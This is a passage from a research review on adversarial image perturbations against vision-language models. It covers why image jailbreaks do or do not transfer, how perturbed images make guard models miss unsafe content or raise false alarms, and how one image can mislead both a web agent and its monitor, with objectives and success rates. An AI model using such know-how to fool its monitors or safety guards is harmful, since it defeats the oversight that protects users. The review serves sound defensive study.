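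Gupta and colleagues gave several VLMs the same 100 images and compared the vectors at different stages. Just after the projector, no two VLMs had similar vectors. In the last layer of the language model, VLMs with the same language model had highly similar vectors. When Gupta and colleagues bypassed the encoder and projector and optimized the vectors just after the projector, the resulting jailbreaks transferred. They conclude that the projectors keep image jailbreaks from transferring. This is consistent with the failure of jailbreaks to transfer between VLMs trained in one stage and VLMs trained in two.

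That failure doesn't follow from the derivation, however, because the derivation assumes that the attacker adds the same vector d to both models' representations. In an image attack, both models receive the same pixels, and each model's own encoder and projector turn them into vectors. If two VLMs computed the same function and their projectors' outputs differed only by a matrix Q, the later weights would undo Q and the image would jailbreak both. So if a jailbreak fails to transfer, the two VLMs must compute different functions, at least on that image.

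Two VLMs with the same frozen encoder could plausibly respond differently to the same adversarial image. Developers train VLMs to give similar answers about ordinary pictures, but no training example shows them how to respond to an image that resembles no photograph and makes the model obey harmful requests. Both models receive the same change Δz in the encoder's output, and to a first approximation their answers shift by $w_1 \cdot \Delta z$ and $w_2 \cdot \Delta z$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe how each responds to that output. Training should make $w_1$ and $w_2$ agree along directions in which the encoder's output varies with the content of pictures, but they need not agree along other directions.

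A perturbation that makes a tank resemble an ambulance moves the encoder's output in a direction that every VLM using that encoder has to interpret to describe ambulances. An untargeted attack needs even less agreement between the models, because it only has to destroy the correct content for any language model relying on it to make mistakes. A jailbreak, however, can exploit any direction that happens to trigger compliance in the surrogate. This would explain why one perturbation ruined the captions of several VLMs with a shared encoder, while the jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer between such VLMs. It also fits the results of Qi and colleagues, whose images made other models' output more toxic without, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, fully jailbreaking them.

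This explanation goes beyond what any of these studies tested. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers' adversarial images have transferred between VLMs, and they list differences that might explain why. Some of those images contained meaningful content, some only had to provoke toxic text, and some aimed at one particular output instead of a general override of instructions. They say it is unclear which difference is decisive. Computing the image through the whole VLM probably does not prevent transfer, because Malik and colleagues did this too, and their perturbations still transferred from FARE to CLIP.

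The merchant's photo is an attack on content rather than a jailbreak, so the fact that image jailbreaks fail to transfer is not evidence that a monitor would resist it.

### Gradients that point the same way

An older explanation concerns only how the outputs respond to the pixels. If $L_V$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise on the victim, a small change δ raises it by about $\delta \cdot \nabla L_V(x)$. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient $\nabla L_S$, the gain on the victim is

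$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_V\|\,\cos\big(\nabla L_S,\, \nabla L_V\big)$$

The perturbation transfers to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Gupta's ratio R is also a cosine between gradients, but at the representation instead of the pixels. If two networks compute the same function but their representations differ by a rotation Q, their pixel gradients are identical. Their gradients at the representation are w and $Q^T w$, which are almost perpendicular if Q is random. In this simple case, the two explanations are compatible.

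Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, looked for the part of the gradient that doesn't transfer. They computed untargeted perturbations on a surrogate CLIP encoder, starting from a real photograph, random noise, or the average of all images in a dataset, and then added each perturbation to the real photograph. All three kinds worked fully on the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine images and text differently from CLIP, the perturbations from noise or the average image lost more of their effect than those from photographs. They kept more of their effect on a convolutional CLIP encoder. The cosine similarities between gradients followed the same pattern.

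Noise contains no objects, so a perturbation computed on it must rely mostly on peculiarities of the surrogate. Yu and colleagues call the part of the gradient that reflects these peculiarities surrogate-specific bias. They estimated it during an attack by computing a second perturbation on a nearly contentless image, then subtracted the part of the main gradient that pointed the same way. With ALBEF as the surrogate, this raised the share of images for which the correct caption lost first place from 57% to 70% on one CLIP model and from 59% to 71% on the convolutional one. On TCL, which is more like ALBEF, the share fell slightly, from 93% to 92%. This pattern would be expected if the subtracted part is specific to the surrogate's family.

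The size of the gain is less certain. The attack also replaces a word in the caption, so the figures don't measure the effect of the image alone. Subtracting slightly more of the gradient lowered the two CLIP results by 6 and 4 points. Yu and colleagues chose how much to subtract using the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result.

Gradient alignment describes when a small perturbation transfers, but it doesn't explain why two models' gradients agree. Alignment is probably low for image jailbreaks, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure it. Zhang and colleagues found that encoders rely on different image patches, which could be one cause of poor alignment. The alignment formula also holds only for small changes, and real attacks take many steps.

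### Similar geometry in the late layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations of two models without requiring that their individual vectors match. Each model processes the same n images. The matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$ contain one row per image, after subtraction of the average row, and the linear version of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X_B^T X_A\|_F^2}{\|X_A^T X_A\|_F\,\|X_B^T X_B\|_F}$$

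CKA in effect makes a table for each model of how similar its vectors are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two tables match. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all of a model's vectors together doesn't change how similar they are to each other, so it doesn't change CKA either. In the case with two numbers and a quarter turn, the networks have a CKA of 1, even though their vectors for the same input are at right angles.

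Nie and colleagues aimed O-Attack at a block of late layers, instead of the final one alone, because of what they measured with CKA. CKA is unaffected by rotations, which is an advantage here. The attacker changes pixels, and each model converts them into its own vectors, so a rotation between those vectors does not make the attack harder.

Whether a vector copied directly from one model to another still works depends on the rotation between the models' representations, and a high CKA can be misleading. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, some pairs of independent language models had a CKA as high as 0.99, yet jailbreak vectors mostly failed to transfer between such models. The paper's printed CKA formula does not subtract the average, which may have inflated some of these values. Cosine similarity separated the fine-tuned models from the independent ones much more clearly than CKA did.

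CKA can't explain the failed image jailbreaks either, because two VLMs with the same frozen encoder have a CKA of exactly 1 at the encoder's output, and the jailbreaks still didn't transfer between them. Nie and colleagues also measured CKA on unaltered photographs, and two models that represent ordinary photographs similarly may respond differently to a perturbed one. O-Attack's success indirectly supports their choice of layers, but it doesn't show that CKA predicts which victim models are vulnerable.

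### A corrupted image and a correct answer

All these explanations concern how a perturbation changes the victim model's internal vectors or its loss, but the model's written answer may still stay the same. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Corrupted but Correct*, using Qwen2.5-VL, 200 photographs and a budget of 16/255. They attacked the encoder first and then the whole model, with the caption "A coconut." as the target. During the attack, the model receives the preceding words of the target caption and only has to predict the next one. The loss can become very low this way, yet the model may still describe the original photograph correctly when it writes freely.

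Arokiaraj and colleagues followed the word "coconut" through the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a vector from an intermediate layer. This gives a ranking of all 152,064 tokens. Their results for three groups of photographs are below. A negative number means the attack moved "coconut" up the ranking, compared with the clean photograph.

| Group | Photographs | Shift where image vectors enter the language model | Shift in its last layer |
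|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the encoder converged, "coconut" appeared in the answer | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Attack on the encoder converged, "coconut" did not appear | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Attack on the encoder did not converge | 153 (50 measured) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

In all three groups, the word had moved up by the time the image vectors entered the language model. In the last group, it then reversed direction around layers 15 to 18 of 28 and fell below its original position. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts every image by a comparable amount, and that whether the corruption affects the answer depends on the language model.

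The evidence for this conclusion is limited. In the third group, the attack on the encoder did not converge, so the encoder may have contributed to the photographs' resistance. The second group isolates the language model's role better, because the attack on the encoder converged and the answer still didn't mention a coconut. But this group has only nine photographs, and "coconut" still ranked higher in the last layer for them than for the clean images.

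Another of their measurements is hard to interpret. They report that once the model has written "A", the rank of "coconut" is exactly 3,488 for every photograph, clean or attacked. They see this as a fixed property of the model that the attack can't change. The identical rank across 200 photographs may instead mean that the measurement didn't depend on the image. The study also covers only one model and one target caption, shows correlations rather than causes, and doesn't test transfer.

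Still, the internal shifts show how transfer could fail even when two VLMs have the same encoder. Both language models would receive the same corrupted vectors, but one might rely on them less than the other. Kim and colleagues saw such a difference between InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have the same encoder. One perturbation misled InstructBLIP about the main object more often than it misled MiniGPT-4. The photograph seems to matter too. In Arokiaraj's tests, 50% to 67% of truck and train images were susceptible, but no bird or bed images were. An established measure of object texture did not predict which images were susceptible.

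### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Published image jailbreaks differ from published attacks on image content in several ways at once, including their aim, perturbation budget, use of crops and scoring. A cleaner test would use several VLMs with the same frozen encoder and optimize two kinds of images through the complete model, with the same budget and number of steps. One kind would aim to make the model describe an object that is not in the photograph. The other would aim to make it output a harmless sentence unrelated to any picture, such as the "Please reset your password" that Schlarmann and Hein used, so researchers wouldn't need to produce jailbreaks.

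If perturbations transfer because the models share training on picture content, the false object should transfer and the unrelated sentence should not. If the projectors block image attacks in general, neither should transfer. If overfitting is the main cause, both should transfer poorly at first and improve when the researchers add random crops or other constraints. The same test should also measure the cosine similarity between the models' gradients, which should be high for the false object and low for the sentence if the first explanation is correct.

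Researchers could test Gupta's explanation more directly by estimating Q from the vectors that two VLMs produce for ordinary photographs, just after their projectors. They would then convert a change d that works in the first VLM to $Q^{-1}d$ and add it to the second VLM's vectors. In the derivation, this restores the full effect, because $\tilde w \cdot Q^{-1}d = w \cdot d$. If the converted change still fails, the two language models differ in more than the arrangement of their vectors.

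To find out how much the language model affects whether an attack transfers, researchers could give the same perturbed photographs to VLMs that share an encoder but have different language models. If the attack fails on the same photographs in every VLM, the cause is probably the encoder or the photographs. If it fails on different photographs in each VLM, the language models or projectors are responsible. Developers who have the weights of both their agent and their monitor could run this test on that pair to learn how often the same image fools both models, and how often it fails on both for different reasons.

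## What perturbed images do to models that check content

An attack that uses one image against both an agent and its monitor has to fool the monitor. Researchers have studied whether images can do this mostly in content moderation, where a model decides whether an image, alone or with text, breaks a safety policy. Moderation is easier to score than agent supervision because each image has a label to compare with the model's decision.

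### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can pass something unsafe, which is a missed alarm, or flag something safe, which is a false alarm. After a missed alarm, a platform might show a violent picture or an agent might complete a bad purchase. A false alarm blocks a legitimate request or halts an agent unnecessarily. One false alarm usually does little harm, but there can be many of them because nearly everything a monitor checks is safe.

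Let π be the share of items that are unsafe, r the share of unsafe items that the monitor detects, and f the share of safe items that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Chi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model, flagged 91.6% of unsafe written replies and 1.6% of safe ones. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, only 5.4% of the model's alarms are real, which is about 17 false alarms for every real one. Reviewers may then start to dismiss alarms without looking.

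Chi and colleagues considered only attacks that cause missed alarms. They wrote in a footnote that forcing false alarms "does not seem to be a useful goal." In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe how a company could use false alarms against a competitor. The company could spread slightly altered photographs of pets or landscapes online. People who used them in requests to the competitor's service would then get rejections, and perhaps penalties for violating its policy. Frustrated users might eventually disable the monitor, and real violations would then go undetected.

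Guards also make errors without any attack. In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from images and texts that look harmless separately but are harmful in combination. Half of the prompts were unsafe, and Llama Guard 3 Vision classified 52% of all prompts correctly, barely better than chance. It let nearly all of the harmful ones through. An attack's effect on a monitor therefore has to be measured against what the monitor detects in unaltered images.

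### Unsafe images that pass as safe

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on moderation using *UnsafeBench* (2024), a collection of 10,000 human-labeled images, some from the web and some AI-generated. They perturbed unsafe images from four categories (illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content) and asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each image contained that type of content. They had no access to either model's weights, but the attack reduced GPT-5.5's average detection rate across the four categories from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

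Both models supported their wrong verdicts with descriptions of harmless scenes. For example, they described violent pictures as showing a decorated kitchen or people walking near a wall. Someone who read only the description would find nothing wrong with it.

The effect on GPT-5.5 was larger than in the captioning test, where O-Attack succeeded on about two thirds of images. The two tests used different images, but causing a missed alarm is also easier, because any harmless description is enough.

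Simpler attacks can work too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary projected gradient descent on several public CLIP models. In hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models misidentify people or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They point out that training a model to refuse more firmly wouldn't help, because it already applies its policy correctly but misperceives the image.

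Nie and colleagues used general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as moderators, and a trained guard might respond differently. In the captioning test, O-Attack succeeded on 88.4% of images with Llama 3.2-Vision, the base model of Llama Guard 3 Vision. This is only indirect evidence about the guard, because it doesn't show how much training on safety labels changed the way the model reads such images.

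### Judging the reply instead of the picture

Chi and colleagues at Meta tested Llama Guard 3 Vision against attackers who have its weights. They perturbed the images in 100 harmful conversations to raise the probability that the guard would answer "safe". They also added computed strings of text to 100 harmful conversations without images. The table shows how often the guard classified the harmful conversations as safe.

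| What the guard judged | What the attacker changed | Missed before the attack | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt with image | Image, by up to 8/255 | 21% | 70% |
| User's prompt with image | Image, without limit | 21% | 82% |
| Agent's reply | Image, by up to 8/255 | 6% | 22% |
| Agent's reply | Image, without limit | 6% | 27% |
| User's prompt, text only | Text added to the prompt | 4% | 72% |
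| Agent's reply, text only | Text added to the prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Agent's reply, text only | Text added to the reply | 16% | 75% |

The guard resisted attacks much better when it judged the reply. Even an attacker who could replace the whole image got only 27% of harmful replies past it. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the guard relying on the text of the reply.

The text attacks support their explanation. Text added to the user's prompt had a modest effect on the guard's judgement of the reply, but text added to the reply itself raised the rate of missed alarms to 75%. So the guard is safer when it judges replies because the attacker usually can't edit them, not because it is inherently harder to fool. To place the computed text in the reply, an attacker would have to get the agent to write it out.

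These tests favoured the attacker, who knew the harmful reply in advance. Chi and colleagues therefore consider the rates a reasonable upper bound in practice, although a stronger attack method could raise them. The samples are also small. With 100 conversations, a measured rate of 22% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference between 22% and 27% could be due to chance.

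Judging the reply protects against a perturbed image only when the harm shows up in the text. If a user uploads a violent picture and asks for a brighter version, the text of the reply may reveal nothing about the picture. Judging the reply also works only if the agent read the image correctly.

O-Attack left fewer detections than Meta's attack on prompts, even though O-Attack had no access to the victims' weights and Meta's attack had full access. Where the harm lies may also explain this difference. A harmful prompt can contain harmful words, which remain when the attacker alters only the image, whereas in UnsafeBench all of the harm is in the picture. O-Attack's perturbation budget was also twice the smaller budget in Meta's test.

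Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout with an early-fusion design, in which the same layers process image and text tokens together from the start. The percentages for Llama Guard 3 Vision don't apply to it.

### Safe images that trigger alarms

Shi and colleagues attacked four guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They sampled 100 everyday photographs from each of two question-answering datasets, kept those that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe, and perturbed them to trigger alarms. The attacker has the weights of the guard under attack but doesn't know what a user will later ask about the image.

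Their objective combines the guard's verdict with the similarity of the image to unsafe pictures. In general form, it is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log P(\text{unsafe} \mid x+\delta,\, T) \;-\; \lambda \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, z_j)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

where T is a sample request, f is the guard's own vision encoder, and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the embeddings of N unsafe pictures. The first term raises the probability that the guard answers "unsafe". The second moves the image's embedding toward the unsafe pictures and gives the nearest ones the most weight. If τ were 0.1, a picture with a similarity of 0.6 would count about 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.2.

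Shi and colleagues use many unsafe pictures as references because matching only one could make the attack copy that picture's colours and textures instead of what unsafe pictures have in common. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one reference picture and 82% with 50.

They then paired each perturbed photograph with ten realistic requests they hadn't used in the computation, such as repainting a van or writing a story about it. The table shows how often the guard flagged these harmless requests when they were paired with photographs from one of the datasets. Results for the other dataset were similar.

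| Guard | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% |

The guards flagged at most 0.4% of requests with unaltered photographs. The rate is this low because Shi and colleagues replaced any request that triggered an alarm on the unaltered photograph. The attack's effect is still large compared with the 5.2% false alarm rate that Chi and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 Vision on ordinary safe prompts.

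The attacker could also choose which category of violation the model reported by taking all the reference pictures from that category. Llama Guard 3 Vision assigned 80.6% of the harmless images to violent crimes in one such test and 79.8% to sex-related crimes in another. A service that penalizes users according to the category could treat an innocent user as a serious offender.

Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 75% to 78% of the perturbed photographs even when no text accompanied them. Shi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that guards tend to flag the whole input if either the image or the text looks unsafe enough. If so, an attacker who controls only the image can trigger an alarm whatever the user writes, but can suppress one only if the text doesn't look unsafe by itself.

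### Why transfer fails in one study and succeeds in others

Shi and colleagues also tried each guard's images on the other three guards. The images triggered alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard used to compute them, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others. Images computed on Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, triggered alarms 0.9% of the time on LlavaGuard and 3.7% on Qwen-Guard. Low transfer helps a company that wants to disrupt a competitor, because the images are unlikely to affect its own guard.

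Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision comes from Llama 3.2-Vision and LlavaGuard from LLaVA-OneVision. The other two guards are more closely related. Cui and colleagues made ShieldVLM by further training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and Shi and colleagues describe Qwen-Guard as built on Qwen2.5-VL. If different encoders fully explained the low transfer, images should have transferred much better between these two guards than between the others, but the transfer rate didn't exceed 3.7% for any pair. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two guards may differ in size and their training may have changed the encoders.

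O-Attack also worked across different encoders. In the captioning test, it used only CLIP surrogates and misled Llama 3.2-Vision, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA v1.6 on at least 88% of images. The last two are relatives of the other guards' base models.

A better explanation is that the first term of Shi's attack depends on one guard's entire calculation, from the pixels to the word "unsafe". Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted their image jailbreaks to a model's written output, and the images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder. Guards also differ in how they state a verdict. Llama Guard 3 Vision begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", whereas ShieldVLM writes an analysis of the image and text before giving its verdict. An image fitted to one format may not work on the other.

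The second term is closer to the attacks that transfer well, but it uses only the encoder of the guard under attack. Shi and colleagues had no reason to use an ensemble because they wanted low transfer.

False alarms might also be inherently harder to transfer than missed alarms. A missed alarm transfers if the other guard classifies an unsafe image as anything harmless, but a false alarm transfers only if that guard classifies a safe image as something its own policy prohibits. These policies differ between guards. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories of unsafe content, LlavaGuard has nine and ShieldVLM has seven.

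*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this explanation. Its method is meant to protect personal photographs from malicious AI editing by making an image editor's own safety checks reject them. It moves a photograph's embedding toward content that the editors' policies forbid, such as graphic violence. It does so on several open encoders and moderation models at once, matching parts of the photograph as well as the whole. Three closed image editors, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, each refused more than 88% of the time. The use of several models, the matching of both the whole image and its parts, and the choice of forbidden content were all critical to this success.

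These refusals come from complete products, so they don't show which component triggered them. An image editor may use a separate moderation model to check the uploaded photograph, and may also check the finished picture. Still, perturbations computed on open models clearly can cause false alarms in systems that the attacker has no access to.

The table compares the three transfer tests.

| | O-Attack on UnsafeBench | Shi and colleagues | Nasery and colleagues |
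|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Missed alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Surrogates | Three CLIP encoders | One guard | Several open encoders and moderation models |
| Objective | Similarity to a target picture and its captions | One guard's verdict, plus similarity to unsafe pictures | Similarity to forbidden content |
| Victims | Two general commercial models | Three other open guards | Three commercial image editors |
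| Result | Detection fell to 9.1% and 1.0% | 0.7% to 3.7% false alarms | More than 88% refusals |

The type of error alone can't explain the pattern, since false alarms transferred in one study but not in the other. The choice of surrogates and the objective are more likely causes, but Shi's attack differs from the other two in both, so we can't separate their effects using these results. The attacked models also differ, and trained guards may be harder to attack by transfer than general models. Researchers could test these explanations by computing Shi's images on several guards at once, with and without the verdict term in the objective, and trying them on a guard that wasn't used to make them.

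Until someone runs that test, the low transfer between the four guards is a weak reason to expect independent errors from two of them combined. An image fitted to one guard's verdict rarely affects another guard, but an attacker who wants to affect both can compute the image on several encoders.

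## When one image misleads both the agent and its monitor

An agent and its monitor fail jointly when the agent acts wrongly because of an image and the monitor, because of the same image, raises no alarm. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{joint failure}) = P(\text{agent misled}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{agent misled})$$

The second factor is the monitor's failure rate on only the cases where the agent has gone wrong. Suppose 40 out of 100 perturbed photos mislead an agent, and the monitor misses 30 of those 40 errors. Both models fail together at a rate of 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. If the monitor also fails on 5 of the other 60 photos, its overall failure rate is 35%. A developer who tested the two models separately and multiplied their failure rates would get 0.40 × 0.35, or 14%, less than half the true rate.

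### What single-model rates imply

Separate tests do limit how large or small the overlap can be. If a share a of images misleads one model and a share m misleads the other, then

$$\max(0,\; a+m-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both misled}) \;\le\; \min(a,\, m)$$

Let a be the share of images that mislead the agent and m the share that mislead the monitor. The share that mislead both can't be larger than the smaller of the two. If a and m add up to more than 100%, the overlap is at least the excess over 100%. If the two models fail independently, the overlap is a × m.

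The table applies this to the captioning results of Nie and colleagues for O-Attack, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the two models.

| Perturbation budget | GPT-5.4 misled | Claude misled | Both, at least | Both, if independent | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| 12/255 | 64% | 63% | 27% | 40% | 63% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 40% | 0% | 21% | 40% |

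At 16/255, it makes little difference whether the errors are independent. If GPT-5.4 were the agent and Claude the monitor, then given their error rates, Claude would misread at least 76% of the images that GPT-5.4 misread. At 8/255, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 77%. The correlation between the two models' errors matters most when each model resists a fair number of attacks, which is also when a developer is most likely to trust the pair.

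These rates measure how often models misread an image, however, and a monitor that misreads an image won't necessarily miss a bad action. Monitors usually check something narrower, such as whether a click fits the user's request. A monitor might misread the picture and still flag the click because of the price printed beside the picture, or read the picture correctly and approve a bad click anyway.

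The same perturbed pictures can also change a model's verdict a great deal under one question and hardly at all under another. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) perturbed pictures by at most 8/255 to raise their scores from VLMs acting as judges of image quality. One scoring method uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what a given text describes. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, this method's average score rose from 63 to 99 out of 100. When the same model wrote out a rating instead, the average rose only from 89.2 to 89.9. With Qwen2.5-VL, scores rose clearly under both methods, from 75 to 89 and from 82 to 93 respectively. Wang and colleagues had the judges' weights and tested them without an agent, so these results don't measure joint failure.

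### Why a shared false picture is worse than noise

Suppose a user asks an agent for a red coffee machine, and a merchant who sells a black one has perturbed the photo so that VLMs describe it as red. The agent clicks on the black machine. A monitor that sees a black machine can detect the mismatch with the request and raise an alarm. If the monitor also sees a red machine, the click looks correct, and comparing it with the request more carefully will make the monitor more confident in approving it.

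If the perturbation only scrambles the image, the monitor may classify it as a game controller instead and flag the purchase for a bad reason, but that would still stop the purchase.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a monitor raises no alert 95% of the time when it sees the same false content as the agent, 30% of the time when it misreads the image in some other way, and 20% of the time when it reads the image correctly. The table compares two attacks that each make the monitor misread 80% of the images that misled the agent.

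| | Same false content | Correct reading | Other misreading | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 70% | 20% | 10% | 74% |
| Untargeted attack | 5% | 20% | 75% | 31% |

The monitor misreads images at the same rate in both rows, but the targeted attack causes more than twice as many missed alarms. Most of the very high success rates on open VLMs with a shared encoder come from untargeted attacks, so they may overstate the danger to a monitor. O-Attack is targeted, so when it succeeds on two models, both have described something close to the same target picture. The 58.8% in the first table is therefore roughly a minimum for misreadings that agree, at least on the main subject.

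An agent and its monitor can agree on the same wrong reading of an image. Agreement between two readings is normally a sign that both are right, and some defences rely on this. *VALD* (2026) describes one that makes several altered copies of an image, collects a model's answers about each, and keeps what the answers have in common. The paper notes that an error which appears in every copy can produce an "incorrect yet mutually corroborated interpretation". In tests on robot models, *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) found that comparing the robot's written plan with its action did no better than chance at detecting an attack that took the check into account. The plan and the action both came from the same corrupted view.

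### The nearest experiment

Wu and colleagues came closest to measuring joint failure. They used 200 web tasks on a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker aimed either to create a false belief about an item, such as a wrong colour or price, or to cause an action, such as adding the item to the cart or leaving a comment.

The agent was GPT-4o, helped by a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture on the page. The attacker had the captioner's weights and perturbed one picture to make the captioner output text the attacker had chosen. This worked for 92% of the captions. GPT-4o didn't always act on the false caption, and the attacker achieved their goal in 31% of tasks.

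Wu and colleagues then added an evaluator, which reviews everything the agent did and decides whether it achieved the user's goal. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes down what went wrong and the agent tries once more. In a separate experiment, they instead used tree search, in which the agent proposes up to three actions at each step and a value function scores them to select one. They could give the evaluator and the value function either the clean caption or the attacked one.

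| Who received the attacked caption | Agent with evaluator | Agent with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 25% | 26% |
| Agent and added component | 36% | 38% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

Adding a component with an accurate caption improved somewhat on the 31% for the agent alone, while adding one with the false caption made the result worse. The agent could be misled even when its own caption was accurate, because the evaluator sometimes rejected good work and gave advice that helped the attacker. With tree search, the agent considers actions it would otherwise be unlikely to take, and a misled value function may select a bad one.

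The evaluator's results split into the two factors of the joint-failure formula. The agent's first attempt served the attacker in 31% of tasks. With the clean caption, the evaluator accepted such an attempt in 18% of all tasks, so it missed 58% of the agent's wrong attempts without being attacked. With the attacked caption, it accepted one in 21% of all tasks, missing 68% of the wrong attempts. The joint-failure rates on the first attempt, 18% and 21%, therefore differ by six tasks out of 200.

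Most of the increase from 25% to 36% came from second attempts, which added 7 points when the evaluator had the clean caption and 15 when it had the attacked one. Some of these retries followed misleading advice, which the evaluator gave in 6% of tasks when attacked and never when it wasn't. If the evaluator had only blocked what it rejected, the attacker would have succeeded in 18% of tasks with the clean caption and 21% with the attacked one, both well below 31%. A monitor that can only veto actions never adds wrong ones, although it may block right ones. The finding that an attacked evaluator is worse than none applies to monitors that advise the agent and have it try again.

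The experiment also differs from the merchant's photo in how the false content reached the two components. They shared a captioner rather than a vision encoder, and received the false content as text. Some of the false captions were commands, which makes those cases closer to prompt injection. Wu and colleagues chose which components received the attacked caption, so their results show what happens after false content reaches both, but not how often one perturbation would fool two separate vision systems.

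Even so, the evaluator rejected about a third of the agent's wrong first attempts when it had the same false caption. A monitor that shares the agent's false view can evidently still catch some errors. Perhaps other information about the page contradicted the caption, or the agent's actions looked wrong for reasons unrelated to the picture. The 58% also shows that accurate information about the image doesn't guarantee an alarm.

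### A small photo on a large screen

Wu and colleagues also ran an attack that doesn't require access to the agent's weights. They computed the perturbation on four CLIP encoders, with a false description as the target, and removed the open captioner. When GPT-4o first captioned each picture separately, 38% of its captions contained the false content, and the attacker achieved its goal in 19% of tasks. When GPT-4o had to rely on the screenshot, where the picture filled less than 5% of the area, the attacker succeeded in 10% of tasks.

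To find out why, they placed four pictures, one of them perturbed, on a blank background and asked the model to select the one that matched the attacker's description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the screenshot, and in half the tests they added text with information about the original picture.

| Picture and screenshot size, in pixels | Relative size | Success without other text | Success with other text |
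|---|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 1/16 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 1/8 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 1/4 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 1/2 | 55% | 38% |

Without other text, the attack succeeded more often when the picture filled more of the screen. If the model always picked one of the four pictures at random, the attack would succeed 25% of the time, so the perturbation achieved very little at the smallest size. Text about the original lowered the success rate in every row. With text present, the picture's size in pixels seems to matter more than its share of the screen, since both tests with 256-pixel pictures had higher success rates than both tests with 128-pixel ones.

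An agent and its monitor may see the same photo at different sizes. If the agent works from the whole page and the monitor gets an enlarged view of the item the agent selected, the photo influences the monitor more than it influences the agent. The enlarged view may also cut off a product title that contradicts the photo. Enlarging the item could therefore make the monitor easier to mislead. On a web page, both factors of the joint-failure formula are probably smaller than O-Attack's rates for whole pictures suggest.

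In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) tested four open VLMs as agents on a mock shop page with five products. They attacked one product's photo, changing it by at most 8/255. The agents selected that product 20.7% of the time with the clean photo and 19.7% of the time with a photo perturbed by Wu's CLIP attack, so that attack had no effect. An attack that used the agents' own weights to draw their attention to the photo raised the rate to 83.7%.

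Seip and Hein take this as confirmation that attacks on CLIP embeddings don't transfer to these VLMs, but a test of one older attack can't support so broad a conclusion. O-Attack also relies on CLIP, and in the captioning test it succeeded on 88% of images with Qwen3-VL and 85% with GLM-4.6V, two of the model families that Seip and Hein used. However, it had twice the perturbation budget and could alter the whole picture, and Seip and Hein did not try it in their shop. It is therefore still unknown how well the best transfer attacks work on a small product photo.

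Their own attack gives some evidence about monitors that share a base model with the agent. They computed photos on Qwen3-VL and tested them on three models that other developers had built by training Qwen3-VL further. On two of these, the success rate stayed within about one percentage point of the rate on Qwen3-VL. On the third, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94% to 58% with prompts that ask the agent to reason before it acts, and from 81% to 35% with prompts that ask only for an action. Photos computed on three open models together had almost no effect on two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A monitor built from the agent's base model could therefore share the agent's weakness, to a degree that depends on the monitor's further training. The monitor would also have a different task from the agent, and a photo that draws a model's attention may change which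 product it selects without changing its answer when asked whether that product is the cheapest.

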